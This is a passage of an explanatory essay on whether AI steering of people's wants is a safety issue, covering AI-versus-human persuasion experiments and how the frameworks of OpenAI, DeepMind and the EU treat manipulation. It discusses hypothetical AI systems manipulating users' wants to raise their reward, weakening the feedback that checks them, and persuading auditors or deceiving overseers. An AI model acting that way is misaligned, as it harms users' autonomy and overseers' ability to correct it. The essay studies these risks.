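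Paternalism becomes a bigger problem when a developer tries to fix the fault. An assistant that refused to order Alice's burger would enforce one of her wishes against another. Removing the reward for changing her wishes is a more modest fix, though it has the drawbacks described earlier. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

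The argument's larger weakness is that nobody has shown a deployed system changing people's wants because the change raised its score. If a system did this, it would clearly be the kind of failure that safety researchers study, and a more capable system could presumably do it better. So the argument justifies testing for the behaviour, but it doesn't show that Maya's feed or her assistant does this.

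### Weakening the check on the system

Another argument starts from how people correct AI systems. They rate answers, complain, refuse consent, switch to a rival or support stricter rules.

1. People correct AI systems largely through such reactions.
2. The reactions are a good check only if they are reasonably independent of the system.
3. A system that shapes what people want also shapes what they approve of, complain about and consent to.

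Therefore, a system that shapes wants weakens the check on itself.

A product that steers its users' wants can make them less likely to complain about it. Most dangerous products don't do this; faulty brakes don't make a driver more willing to accept a crash. When users complain less, faults unrelated to their wants may also go unnoticed. If Maya has grown attached to her assistant, she may forgive its bad advice about her tax form and not complain to the company.

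How much it matters that products steer people's wants depends on how many independent checks remain. The checks on the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 were slow but worked.

Consumer protection law is one remaining check, and a critic could say it already covers the problem. American law forbids unfair and deceptive trade practices, and European law forbids commercial practices that materially distort an average consumer's behaviour. Neither requires the customer to be unhappy, so a regulator could act against a hidden payment in Reply C even if every user gave the answer a thumbs-up. The verdict against Meta and Google and the states' settlement with Meta also did not require anyone to decide whether addictive design was an AI safety problem.

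Consumer law is probably the better tool for Reply C, but it fits Reply D less well. American law counts a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. But Maya could avoid the nightly chat by closing the app, and she might testify that she enjoys it.

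Legal remedies also tend to come late. Kaley's trial took place about 14 years after she began using YouTube. Safety testing before release could in principle find a fault before anyone grows up with it, but a company would need to run long studies to find one that develops over years. An independent regulator is the kind of check that people need, according to the argument, so good consumer law would reduce the danger without refuting the argument.

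### A few advisers for very many people

The remaining argument concerns scale.

1. A few AI systems advise very many people.
2. Each system tends to push its users in similar directions.
3. Small pushes in the same direction add up across a population, whereas pushes in different directions partly cancel out.

Therefore, a few systems could shift what a whole society wants, even if hardly anyone notices a change in themselves.

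Suppose a thousand doctors each have a favourite remedy for insomnia. Their patients try many different remedies, and people gradually learn which work. If a single AI assistant advises all those patients and slightly favours magnesium, more of them try magnesium and fewer discover anything else. Koralus worries about this loss of decentralised learning. He thinks nudging on the scale of AI could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

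The first premise is true of how people use assistants today, since ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a week, but it is less true of the technology. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers could train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. The finding comes from three experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that they covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. A persuasive small model would still need to find an audience like the one the big assistants already have.

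Whether the second premise holds depends on the type of steering. A paid recommendation pushes everybody towards the same mattress, but flattery pushes each person further towards what they already had in mind, so it might make people's wants more varied. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about paid recommendations and shared biases than about sycophancy.

Sceptics also doubt that the pushes have much combined effect. People have often overestimated how well persuasion works. The story of the cinema that boosted its snack sales with invisible messages was a hoax, and television advertising barely changes the sales of established brands. Political advertising had small effects across 59 randomised experiments. One large study has tested whether AI's effects are similarly small in single conversations.

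### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled people in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at AISI or Oxford.

In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

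The table shows how many points on the scale opinion shifted beyond the control group's shift, and how many points further the AI models moved people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
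| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best performers in every group except the ordinary people could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues, and their coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but coaching did not significantly improve their results. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the human's group.

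The AI models' advantage seems to have come mostly from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people were persuaded.

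Accuracy mattered much less. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had made things up, and people felt they learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This somewhat supports the argument about checks, since users who cannot detect false claims will not mark them down. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims could persuade its auditors, but they did not test this.

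Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These results come from randomised experiments against strong human competition, so they are hard to dismiss as another panic about persuasion. They may still overstate what happens outside an experiment. The participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger. The human persuaders might also have done better face to face, or with people who already trusted them.

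### One conversation and many months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had taken part in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. (The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.)

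So Claude persuaded people to make a donation without giving them a lasting disposition to donate. Since a want is a disposition to choose, the follow-up is better evidence than the first result about whether persuasion creates wants. The opinion experiments are less relevant, because someone can come to agree that magnesium helps people sleep without wanting to take any.

Steering someone's wants over months would also work differently from winning an argument. The assistant doesn't need to defend a position, the person comes back by choice, and each push can be tiny. We can learn little about this from a single conversation, because the result depends on the effect of repeated pushes.

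Suppose, with invented numbers, that one evening's chat raises Maya's wish to keep chatting by 2 points, and that a tenth of the remaining increase fades each day. A month after a single chat, less than a tenth of a point is left. If she chats every evening and each chat has the same effect, the increase reaches about 19 points in a month. But people may get used to an influence. If each chat adds only half as much as the one before, the total increase never exceeds 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects, and their data don't show which of these patterns is closer to the truth.

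Even the 19 points would fade if Maya stopped chatting, unless she had changed something else in the meantime, such as by letting friendships lapse. The X users made this kind of change when they followed activists' accounts, which they kept following after the algorithm was turned off.

The sceptics are therefore right that no one has measured a large, lasting effect of AI conversation on what people want. But the scale argument requires only small effects, and an effect of 1.9 points ten months after one conversation is not obviously negligible if a billion people have several conversations a week.

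### How safety frameworks classify manipulation

Someone could accept all of this and still object to the word "safety". If the word covers late-night chats and sponsored mattress recommendations as well as engineered diseases, researchers and regulators may spend less time on the diseases.

OpenAI reasons this way in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before release. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

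An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. OpenAI dropped it from the 2025 version, saying that persuasion does not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.

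A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy to be tracked. Steering wants is plausible and partly measurable, but no one has shown that it is severe, and sellers did it long before AI. It is also gradual, so it would meet the last condition only if nobody could undo it. According to the argument about checks, people would come to approve of the change, which could make it impossible to undo.

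The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's case unpersuasive. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The old framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he thinks it would be odd not to test for that. In the version on the forum LessWrong, he also objects that persuasion is no longer even in the framework's lower tier, the research categories.

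One reply to the worry about attention comes from OpenAI's rules for that lower tier, which cover capabilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other risks, such as a model's ability to deceive the systems that oversee it. The ability to talk human overseers out of their doubts would seem to qualify for the same reason. The ability to persuade Maya to stay up late would not, so this argument supports a narrow category about oversight rather than a broad one about steering wants.

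OpenAI has returned to the subject because of European rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to comply with part of the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code requires these providers to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The concern about manipulation is that strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, could threaten democracy and fundamental rights.

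The European approach covers harms that don't involve deaths or huge financial losses. A framework text that uses the same four categories, on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), defines systemic risks to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society at large. A slow change in what millions of people want could in principle count.

OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets such legal duties. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it covers, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and sets risk levels only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, particularly against influence operations. That makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which investigators can trace to an account, but it is less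 convincing for steering by the assistant itself, since every user's account would look normal.

OpenAI says it still bases its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting that framework, so persuasion's place in it could change again.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind define manipulation more broadly. They distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process, which fails to respect a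 person's ability to decide for herself. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, even if the person ends up no worse off. They measure process harm partly because a company can observe a model's tactics before release, when no outcomes exist yet.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers influence and manipulation under malicious use. It says that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments, but that evidence of widespread effects outside experiments is limited. It covers reliance on AI and AI companions separately, under risks to human autonomy, which it groups with other effects on society that don't require a malicious user.

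Only that second category plainly fits Reply D. The others mostly concern someone using a model against the public, such as a government interfering in an election, or harm on a larger scale than one product's teasers are likely to cause. Maya's case involves no outside attacker, and the company that benefits from her habit would also have to report it.
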